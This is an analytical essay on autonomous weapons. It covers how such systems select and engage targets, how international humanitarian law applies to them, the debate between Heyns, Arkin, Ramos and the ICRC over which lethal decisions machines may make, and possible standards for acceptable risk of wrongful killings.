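# Human judgement and acceptable risk in lethal decisions by autonomous weapons

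## What an autonomous weapon decides and what counts as a wrongful killing

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Engaging a target means applying force to it, for example with gunfire, a missile or a drone that dives and explodes. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a warship. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) writes that the US Navy has used it since 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Land mines are a cruder case because they explode under whoever sets them off, without anyone choosing the victim.

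Most of these weapons have remained tolerable because of where militaries use them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, surveyed current practice in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The usual targets are enemy missiles, radars and warships, most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians, and a person who can intervene watches almost all of them in real time. These practices are loosening as machine learning lets weapons recognise targets in busier and faster-changing surroundings. A weapon that targets trucks near a village is more likely to kill the wrong people than a gun pointed at the sky over open sea.

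### From detection to damage assessment

NATO doctrine sets out seven steps for dealing with a target that turns up unexpectedly: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. If the target is a rocket launcher on the back of a truck, a drone's camera might first detect a vehicle (find). Analysts or software then work out exactly where it is and what it is (fix), which is the identification step. The drone keeps it in view (track). Somebody chooses this vehicle over other possible targets, checks that the law and the force's own rules allow an attack, and picks a weapon (target), which is the selection step. The weapon strikes (engage). Afterwards, people gather information the strike has revealed (exploit), and judge what it hit and whether to strike again (assess).

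When there is more time, the middle of that sequence involves many more people and reviews. NATO's political council decides which types of target the staff may consider. Intelligence officers describe each candidate, other staff check the sources, and validation reviewers check whether the target is lawful. Planners estimate the civilian harm before they approve anything. Immediately before firing, the crew must still confirm that the target in front of them is the one on the list.

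Either a person or, in principle, software can decide at any of these points, though Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole process. An autonomous weapon normally takes over the final part. Before activation, people choose a category of target, build a "target profile" (the shape, heat, speed or radar signal that the sensors look for) and set how close a match must be. After activation, the weapon compares what it senses with the profile and strikes if the match is close enough. A machine "decides" only in the sense that it makes this comparison. It doesn't assess whether the attack is right, and lawyers disagree about how far the comparison can replace a person's check that the attack is lawful.

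### What is left for a person to do

People who work on these weapons often sort them by whether a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". These phrases are vague and are easier to understand through examples of real systems.

With a fire-and-forget missile, a person approves each attack. The pilot identifies an enemy vehicle, locks the missile onto it and fires, and the missile then steers itself. The pilot may be unable to call it back, but chose the target. The ICRC does not consider a missile an autonomous weapon if it merely locks on to a target someone has already picked.

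A sailor supervises the Phalanx and can stop it, but during an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no input from the crew. The sailor's power to stop it is less useful when there is little time to notice a mistake, as when a missile is seconds from the hull.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into), needs no human involvement after activation. Sari describes how it works in a shorter article for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It picks up radar emissions, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. Engineers and officers decided in advance that such radars are lawful targets, but they do not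 know which radar the Harpy will hit, or when.

The same weapon can also move between these arrangements. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, learns before a strike what a type of target looks like and matches its camera's view against that. The user sets a policy that determines whether it may go on to a secondary target. Changing that policy changes the person's part in the attack without changing the bomb, which makes it hard to write a definition of an autonomous weapon.

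### Software that recommends

Most automation in targeting today is in decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person formally decides on the attack. Project Maven, an American programme, runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, imagery and location data before it raises an alert, for instance to see whether a flagged phone is at a particular address. Neither system can hurt anyone by itself, because at least one human decision comes between its output and an attack.

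Autonomous weapons apply the force themselves, so the law on weapons covers them. The ICRC leaves decision-support software out of its definition, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that the text then under discussion among states would not cover it either. But Sari acknowledges that, in practice, some of these tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming what is on the screen. The software falls outside the definition whether an officer spends five seconds on each proposal or investigates for an hour, though a civilian it has wrongly flagged is much safer with the officer who investigates.

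### Capability or intention

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The Phalanx meets that test because its operator may step in but does not have to. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because this second definition depends on intent, a weapon that can pick its own targets fits both definitions if its owners intend it to fire only at targets an operator has picked. The label matters because the directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

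On 4 September 2026, the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report that characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026, in EJIL: Talk!) quotes the paragraph, which describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, and kill in doing so, without a human operator intervening. The paragraph is not binding, and in November the convention's members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

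The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the intended reading on record shortly before the adoption, which took place without a vote. The United Nations transcript of that session comes from speech recognition and is not an official record, so its wording is less reliable than its sense, which is clear enough. On the Chair's reading, the whole characterisation, including the manner of engagement, depends on what a weapon can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A bomb whose software lets it choose among targets therefore falls within the characterisation even if the air force that owns it has only ever used it on preselected ones. The same applies to lethality. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of that December, already covered a weapon whose user happened to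 destroy only objects with it, and on the Chair's reading a gun that can kill is covered even when it is fired only at missiles.

Under the text, a system given a set of potential targets stays inside the characterisation, while one limited to a "specific group of targets" does not. The Chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. An officer who designates four particular trucks on the north road has therefore selected the targets, but one who designates any truck of that model in the valley has only described a category, and the weapon does the selecting. Without that reading, a state could call "enemy vehicles" a specific group and exclude almost any weapon from the characterisation. The distinction is harder to apply if a convoy scatters, or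 a civilian lorry joins it, after the officer has designated it. The designated vehicles must then be distinguished from any others, and if the weapon does this, it is again selecting targets.

Two other wording choices drew criticism, one as too narrow and the other as too broad. The experts dropped the verb "identify" from their draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported worries that the verb would narrow the scope. This could happen if a state gave a person a token part in identification and then declared the weapon not autonomous. Sari is more concerned that "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated", is too broad. It could cover a sensor that feeds a weapon one day and does something else the next, so sensors and computers that are not weapons themselves might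 need a legal review as part of one. The Chair maintained that the new phrase has the same meaning as the old one. Going by the words alone, Sari seems to be right, because equipment can operate together with a gun without the gun needing it.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles, and its duties fall on people. Three of its rules matter most here.

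Distinction means that attackers may aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. The Lieber Institute article contrasts a truck-mounted rocket launcher, which is a lawful target, with an ice-cream van, which is not, even if the two look alike to a sensor. Some things, such as warships, are military by nature. A house, however, becomes a military objective when gunmen fire from it and may stop being one when they leave. The ICRC considers generalised target profiles ill-suited to such cues.

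Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking the launcher in an empty field raises no difficulty. If the same launcher is beside a full apartment block, it is still a military objective, but attacking it may be illegal. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

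Before and during an attack, the attacker must take precautions by doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack when the facts change. If a launcher is about to drive onto an empty road, and little would be lost by waiting, the commander should wait.

All of this assumes that someone examines the particular target, a point on which lawyers disagree. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that to a machine. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must therefore make sure beforehand that every strike it could carry out, anywhere in its area and period of operation, will comply with the law. Sari replies that people cannot fully do this. The duty to verify applies to the specific thing the weapon hits, which it has not yet found at activation, so part of the duty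 remains after launch, when only the machine can perform it. If people had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not go that far.

Sari's logic seems sound, but it leaves open whether the machine performs its part well enough. The ICRC's demand is also more achievable than it sounds in a narrow setting. If only an incoming missile can trigger the gun, its user can be confident about every strike without knowing which missile will come. The disagreement begins to matter in practice when the target resembles its surroundings.

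### The kinds of wrongful engagement

A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked, or one whose expected civilian harm was excessive. An autonomous weapon can cause a wrongful engagement in several ways.

| Kind | Example | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian taken for a fighter | A farmer with a long tool on one shoulder matches the profile of an armed man | The match was false |
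| A fighter who is out of the fight | A soldier has raised both hands, or lies wounded | The profile covers soldiers and has no test for surrender or injury |
| Friendly forces | An allied truck of the enemy's model drives into the area | The profile fits both sides |
| A target whose status has changed | Gunmen leave a house after activation and a family returns | The human assessment was right at activation and out of date at the strike |
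| Excessive incidental harm | The weapon hits the right launcher, beside a full apartment block | Nobody weighed the surroundings |

IHL protects fighters who clearly show that they are surrendering, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. If evaluators check only whether a weapon hit an enemy soldier, they will record the killing of a surrendering soldier as a success.

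The table includes friendly fire even though shooting an ally by mistake usually doesn't breach distinction, which protects civilians and not the attacker's own side. It belongs there because the technical failure is the same. A weapon that cannot tell an allied truck from an enemy one will probably do no better with a civilian truck of that model.

Changes of status overlap with the other kinds, so a soldier who surrenders after launch belongs in two rows. They have their own row because a more accurate classifier may not help. If the sensors cannot detect that the gunmen have left, the weapon will correctly identify the house and strike it. The ICRC regards attacks on people as especially hard because a person's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike.

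Recognition accuracy also does not measure incidental harm. A system's false positive rate is the share of unlawful targets it encounters that it wrongly classes as lawful. A weapon with a false positive rate of zero could correctly recognise the launcher and still level the apartment block.

A civilian death does not by itself prove that an engagement was wrongful. Suppose a weapon destroys an ammunition truck and the blast kills a delivery driver parked nearby. The death is lawful if the commander expected roughly that harm and it was not excessive for what the attack would gain. If the weapon instead mistook the delivery van for the ammunition truck and killed the driver, the engagement was wrongful. Both cases add one death to the casualty count, so an investigator also needs to know what kind of target the weapon was set to match, what it struck and what harm the people who launched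 it expected.

Whether anyone is at fault for a wrongful engagement is a separate question. According to the Lieber Institute article, the appeal judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader convicted of war crimes, looked to what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. If a commander took every feasible precaution, an engagement can therefore be wrongful without breaching the law.

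## Deciding which lethal decisions a machine may never make

Any weapon can kill the wrong person, so those who authorise an autonomous weapon usually have to decide what rate of such errors is acceptable. Some critics hold that for certain killings no error rate would be low enough. If they are right, there is no point in measuring the rate for those killings.

One way to sort their objections is to ask which would still apply to a machine that never made a wrongful engagement of any kind. Some would no longer apply, such as the worry that a weapon will mistake a child with a stick for a gunman. Other objections would remain, such as the concern that a state that no longer risks its own soldiers might go to war more readily, however accurate its machines are.

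The objection that machines make too many errors usually supports a ban only until they improve. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) that the speed of technical change is a major problem for any rule based on the current state of technology. But a practical objection can justify a permanent ban if nobody could ever gather the evidence that a machine errs rarely enough.

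### Death by a process that cannot grasp a life

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, made the best-known argument against using even an unerring machine. In a 2013 UN report, he supposed that armed robots could obey IHL and would, on average, save lives. He wrote that it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If so, nothing could justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". He meant this to cover enemy fighters as well as civilians, so it applies even to killings that IHL permits.

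Heyns's reason is that a human being ought to make the decision to kill and bear the weight of it. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality". When a machine chooses, nobody deliberates about the person who dies, and Heyns repeats others' comparison of this to exterminating vermin. The philosopher Peter Asaro had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 on legal grounds. According to Heyns, Asaro finds in IHL an unstated requirement that a human decide to use lethal force, which makes any death a machine decides on arbitrary, whoever the victim is. *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), gives the plainest version of the argument, that an inanimate machine cannot understand or respect the value of life, yet would have the power to take it.

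Some people who worry about these weapons do not accept the dignity argument. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists several writers who make it and others, including Birnbacher and Pop, who criticise the reliance on it.

One difficulty for the dignity argument is that older weapons, such as artillery shells and mines, cannot grasp the value of a life either. Heyns counts this among the reasons states banned mines, but the ban covers only anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines, which kill drivers, remain lawful. A defender of the argument can point out that a gunner decided to fire the shell, but the gunner may have had only a grid reference and never thought about the individuals there. Most shelling and bombing would therefore fail a requirement that a person consider each victim. If the requirement is only that a person decide to use force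 in that place, the officer who switches on an autonomous weapon meets it too.

A narrower version of the objection may escape the problem. It requires only that a person chose the target, even if it was just a trench, and could have called off the attack after learning more about it. Heyns leaves room for this, because he objects to losing the moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The narrower version would rule out a drone that hunts individuals through a town, but not most artillery. However, it makes the objection depend on how much deliberation actually takes place, so the objection is less absolute than it first appears.

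Victims may also care more about surviving than about whether a human or a machine decides. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would wrongly kill ten residents and machines would wrongly kill five. A resident who doesn't know whether she will be among the dead has good reason to choose the machines, and it would be odd to tell her that her dignity requires the soldiers. Heyns might answer with his comparison to courts, which avoid trying people in their absence, however strong the evidence. But a defendant who is present can reply to the charge, whereas an enemy soldier has no chance to reply whether the shooter is a human sniper or a machine.

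Heyns's argument about mercy is the hardest part of his case to answer. People can show more restraint than the law requires. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a stream, but may decide not to. A machine built only to meet the legal standard would shoot, and the death would not be counted among its legal errors. Designers could give it stricter rules, such as only returning fire, but it would still be following a rule rather than responding to the man.

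It is unclear how often soldiers hold back from firing. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin cites wartime interviews with 400 American soldiers. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned those interviews. Arkin interprets the figure as a difficulty in getting people to fight, but Heyns could equally interpret it as restraint.

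### Whether machines could break the law less often

Arkin thinks the greater danger is what people do when they don't hold back. He relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property needlessly or hitting or kicking someone. Some 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say that they would. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

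A robot would be neither angry nor afraid. Because it need not protect itself, it could move closer to someone who might be a combatant and fire only if that person fired first. Heyns concedes that robots "can shoot second". Arkin adds that robots could carry better sensors, combine information faster and report abuses by the soldiers beside them. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin believes this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules engineers had coded into it.

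The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) reaches a related conclusion, arguing that critics of these weapons imagine an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. A machine has a lower standard to beat when compared with the soldiers in the Surgeon General's survey.

Arkin does not claim that machines can outperform human soldiers yet. The "daunting problems remaining" that he lists include telling combatants from non-combatants and turning the law into something a machine can reason with. Arkin (2015) proposed using the weapons only for narrow missions, such as countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone, in wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies, with soldiers still present. He also backed a moratorium until it was clear whether the weapons could bring humanitarian benefits, and said he would not oppose a ban if they could not. He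 therefore disagrees with campaigners mainly about what should happen if the evidence shows that they can.

The survey cannot show whether soldiers or machines would wrongly kill more often. It covers attitudes and mostly lesser abuses, gives no rate at which soldiers wrongly kill, and does not cover machines. A proper comparison would give trained soldiers and the machine the same task in the same conditions, with civilians present, people trying to surrender and an enemy trying to deceive them, and count the wrongful engagements by each. The total number of wrongful engagements matters too. Suppose soldiers get 2 engagements in every 100 wrong and the machine gets 1. If the machines are cheap enough that an army fights 500 engagements instead of 100, wrongful engagements rise from 2 to 5.

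It also matters what an autonomous weapon is compared with. Bo (2025), replying to Heller, disputes the whole "Humans vs. AWS" comparison and its promise of unprecedented accuracy. One flaw in the comparison is that a frightened soldier with a rifle is not the only alternative. The same sensors and software could advise a person, and Arkin welcomes research on advisory systems. A person operating an armed robot by remote control has no need to shoot first either. These arrangements don't remove every human failing. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes drone pilots whose fatigue, distress and mental overload lead to slower reactions and mistakes. But an autonomous weapon should have to outperform a well-equipped person. Otherwise, Arkin's argument supports only giving people better equipment.

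A machine's lack of emotion also does nothing to prevent an atrocity that somebody orders. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes genocide, collective punishment and strategic usefulness. These are often the aims of governments and commanders, who would still have them after replacing their soldiers with machines. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons, cites colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide as examples of systematic violence. Some conscripts refuse orders to commit atrocities. An ethical governor might block such orders too, unless the people giving them also control the software.

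### An error under full human control

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, has seen the harm a human mistake can do and still wants people to decide. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

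He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting the machine make the decision. In close combat on the ground, a child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from context and behaviour. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where situations are less ambiguous.

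The story supports his conclusion less well than it might seem to. It shows that a trained officer with good information and full control can attack his own side, which supports Arkin. The reports all agreed, and the people making them had been fighting for most of a day. But the story doesn't show that a machine would have done better, because one given the same intercepts and mistaken sightings might also have fired. One incident cannot show how often either would err. The evidence does fit a machine that advises, since Ramos had no warning that his information might be wrong. Someone also answered for the mistake straight away, which is relevant to the separate problem of who is responsible when a machine errs.

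Ramos's argument about judgement has to stand without the story, and most of it is about errors. If a machine could reliably tell the playing child from the bomber, the objection would lose its force. Ramos replies that more data will not solve the problem, because the limits are built into how AI works. That is a strong claim about future machines, and it is not enough to show that today's machines do better in a clear sky than in a ruined street. His point that enemies deliberately blend into their surroundings is more convincing. Opponents will study any weapon that works and learn to fool it, so an accuracy figure from last year may not hold this year.

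### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but not all. In Al-Monitor (2026), its representative, Gisel, calls for bans on the two "most unacceptable" categories: weapons that target people, and weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.

The first ban would forbid developing or using the weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording that covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC asked states to add this prohibition because the experts' draft of July 2026 did not include one.

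The difficulty of recognising surrender is one of the main reasons to bar machines from some lethal decisions. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC's position paper describes one soldier putting down a weapon to raise both hands and another preparing to shoulder a weapon and attack. In sensor data, the two movements could look much the same. Wounded soldiers are just as hard to recognise. They may lie unconscious, make incoherent gestures from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines for treatment, which looks like an attack from a distance.

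Large numbers of these weapons would make this worse. IHL forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks a commander may break that rule by sending out a swarm that cannot recognise the wounded or the surrendering, because it will keep striking people who are already out of the fight. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons. In policing, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

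Most of these reasons concern errors and misuse, so a machine that made no errors would weaken the case for the ban. The ICRC also calls these weapons ethically unacceptable, but its legal paper sets the ethics aside. The legal case still looks strong for now. For Arkin's argument to succeed, machines would have to match people at tasks such as recognising surrender, and Arkin himself lists target discrimination as unsolved.

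The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is meant to rule out weapons whose users cannot know what they will strike. A weapon can be unpredictable because it keeps learning after activation, or because the members of a swarm interact in ways nobody planned. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Commanders already rely on probabilities when they use artillery, but shells scatter around an aim point that a person chose, and gunners know roughly how far. Opacity would do no harm in a machine that never erred, but its users would need some way of knowing that it never erred. A long record of good results might justify trusting a machine nobody understands, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose workings are obscure, but the record covers only the conditions in which people collected it, and an enemy has every reason to change them.

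### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new bans say that existing law is enough. It forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on people who are surrendering or wounded. Using a weapon that cannot comply is already illegal, and they see no reason to ban one that can. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the group of experts that the references to control and human judgement in the group's final report create no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He considers bans and overregulation counterproductive, because well-designed weapons in experienced hands can improve compliance with the law.

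The ICRC accepts that a rigorous legal review under existing law should already produce many of the limits it wants. But states disagree about what existing law requires, and they have often banned weapons that the general rules did not absolutely prohibit. The ICRC's main precedent is landmines. States agreed on some restrictions in 1980 and added fencing, monitoring and time limits in 1996. A year later, most of them decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines, which people set off, and banned them outright, while leaving anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ICRC also notes that bans have worked best when adopted before anyone fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. Anti-personnel mines have not disappeared because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do.

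The choice is partly about whom to trust, because under existing law each state mostly judges its own weapons and outsiders seldom see the tests. Outsiders could check compliance with a ban on target profiles that represent people more easily than a promise that the software recognises surrender, although they would still need access to the software. If Arkin is right that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, some civilians would die because of the ban. A treaty could limit those deaths by providing for a review once someone has the comparative evidence he calls for. If Heyns is right that it is wrong for a machine to decide at all, the review would serve no purpose.

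### Launching nuclear weapons

Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest candidate for a decision that machines may never make, and the reasons don't depend on dignity. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, opens with the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The Soviet Union was on alert and feared retaliation because its forces had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he correctly reported a false alarm.

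The airliner shows that people make terrible decisions too, and one officer's good sense proves little about people in general. The stronger reason to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons is that real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose a system catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days, the system would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A machine that launched on each alarm would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake, even though the system was right on 99.99% of days. Engineers also cannot measure its performance against real attacks, since there have been none, and nobody could undo the first mistaken launch.

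One argument for automatic launch is that it would deter surprise attacks on a country's leaders, because the enemy would know that killing them would not prevent retaliation. But a state can achieve much the same deterrence by hiding missiles in submarines and deciding in advance which surviving officers may order a launch.

Even if a warning system never made a mistake, a person would still have to decide whether to retaliate. A leader who knows that an attack is real may still choose not to kill tens of millions of people in return. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in a political statement rather than a treaty, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

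### An armed sentry on a closed border

An autonomous gun might guard a fenced strip between two hostile states, where nobody lives and signs forbid entry. Its target profile is the heat and shape of a person. When it detects someone, it broadcasts a warning, and it fires if the person keeps coming. Somebody who crosses the fence at night could be a raider, a defector or a farmer looking for a lost cow.

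On Heyns's strict view, the gun is unacceptable even if everyone who crosses is an enemy soldier, because nobody decides to kill the particular person. Arkin names guarding a demilitarised zone as a suitable mission, but he would want soldiers nearby and proof that the gun performs better than they do. Ramos does not discuss borders. The fence removes much of the confusion he worries about, but the gun still cannot determine why the person is there, so he would probably let it alert a guard but leave any shooting to the guard. The ICRC's ban would clearly cover the gun, because a person's presence triggers the gun. The fence would be a familiar remedy to the ICRC, because states tried fencing off mines before they banned them.

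People who think existing law is enough could not simply approve the gun. A civilian who ignores a sign is still a civilian, and if the two states are not at war, the stricter rules on police use of force apply. Firing at anyone who keeps walking would probably be unlawful in either case.

Suppose the army changes the gun so that it fires only at someone who has fired first. Heyns himself thought that a weapon set only to return fire might comply with IHL on a traditional battlefield, so existing law might permit this gun in wartime. Arkin would then have a good candidate for a trial. The ICRC's ban would still forbid the gun, and the strict dignity objection would still apply.

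If the army instead sets the gun to recognise only armoured troop carriers, the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people no longer applies, although its other proposed limits would. Heyns's objection still applies, because a carrier may hold ten soldiers and nobody will have decided to kill any of them in particular. The ICRC treats carriers differently from people mainly because a machine can recognise a carrier more reliably than it can recognise a surrender.

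## Setting the acceptable risk of a wrongful killing

When a state leaves a lethal decision to a machine, someone has to decide how often the machine may be wrong. Acceptable risk is the probability or expected number of wrongful engagements that those who authorise a weapon will permit. IHL has rules for an attacker who is in doubt, but none of them specifies a numerical threshold.

### Doubt and mistakes in the law

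The main rules for cases of doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship, for military action. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* treats the presumption about people as a cornerstone of international humanitarian law, but notes that states' practice has diverged.

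If the slightest doubt were enough to stop an attack, almost no attack could go ahead. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply the presumption about people only where "substantial doubt" remained after the commander had assessed the available information. That standard is still vague, but soldiers with rifles can apply it because they never have to state in advance how sure they need to be. The engineer who sets an autonomous weapon's match threshold has to enter a value, which then determines how much doubt will stop the weapon from attacking.

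Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations, so attackers with more time and equipment must do more. An army with a drone over the road and an hour to spare has to look for longer than a patrol under fire. Even if a weapon's error rate were low, an army would still have to add a second sensor if it could easily do so.

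Courts ask what the attacker could reasonably have believed, as the appeal judges did in Karadžić's case. In 2003, international judges convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo. They assessed proportionality in a similar way, by the harm that a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

That test suits a decision about a single target, but works less well when a commander authorises a thousand engagements by a weapon that gets about 1% of them wrong. The commander may reasonably believe that each target is lawful, yet be practically certain that some of the engagements will be wrongful. The test gives no way of deciding whether ten wrongful engagements are too many.

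The United States has not joined the protocol, and its position on presuming civilian status has changed. According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, contained any such presumption. The manual's drafters feared that a presumption would put civilians in more danger by encouraging fighters to hide among them. In July 2023 the Pentagon changed the text. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon stressed at the time that commanders could still act fast on good-faith assessments.

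The revision does not specify how much information overcomes the presumption. In another Lieber Institute article, a lawyer who has advised on strikes complained that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that legal advisers cannot tell a commander what degree of certainty is enough. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also thought it unclear how the changes would be implemented. The complaint is fair, but the protocol has the same gap. Negotiators have not filled it either, and the CCW experts removed wording on reliability from their text.

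### Five possible standards

The law sets no figure for acceptable risk, so those who authorise weapons need some other standard. In a hypothetical trial, trained soldiers, an autonomous weapon, and soldiers advised by that weapon's sensors and software all do the same task. The soldiers wrongfully kill one civilian in 6 of every 100 engagements, the weapon does so in 4, and the assisted soldiers do so in 2.

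| Standard | What it permits in this example | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | Neither the weapon nor the soldiers | The attacker's own troops, and anyone the enemy goes on to harm |
| Human baseline | The weapon, because 4 is less than 6 | Civilians near the targets |
| Best available human-machine team | Only the assisted soldiers | Civilians, but fewer of them, and troops who may have to wait for an answer |
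| A cap of 10 expected wrongful deaths | The weapon, for up to 250 engagements | Civilians, up to a total fixed in advance |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | The weapon, if its owners have made every improvement worth its cost and cannot practicably use the team | Civilians, for whatever risk remains |

A standard of no errors is close to achievable in a few settings, such as a gun at sea that reacts only to incoming missiles. Elsewhere it would also forbid rifles, since soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people. Refusing all risk also moves the risk to other people, since a rocket launcher left unattacked may fire on a town. Someone who wants this standard for a weapon used among civilians wants a ban in effect, and would do better to argue for one openly.

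The human baseline is easy to explain, and Heller's comparison of machines with real soldiers suggests it. But the result depends on which soldiers the evaluators choose. Rested troops make fewer mistakes than troops who have fought for twenty hours, and an army with careless soldiers would get a more lenient standard for its machines. An average can also hide differences in who is killed. If soldiers' mistakes kill all sorts of people while the machine's mistakes mainly kill farmers carrying long tools, those farmers may be worse off even if fewer people are wrongly killed overall.

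Comparing the weapon with the best available team solves part of this problem. In the example, the same technology would save two more lives per 100 engagements if it advised a person, so the army has no good reason to let it act alone. But a team isn't always available, because an enemy can jam the link to an operator, or a missile may arrive before anyone could respond. The weapon should then be compared with whatever else would work in those conditions. Because operators are expensive, armies will be tempted to claim that a team is unavailable, so they should have to prove that it is.

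Only the cap limits the total number of expected deaths. Under a cap of ten expected deaths, the weapon could carry out 250 engagements, the unassisted soldiers about 166 and the assisted soldiers 500. However, the cap gives no one a reason to cause fewer deaths than it allows, and officers may come to feel entitled to cause all ten.

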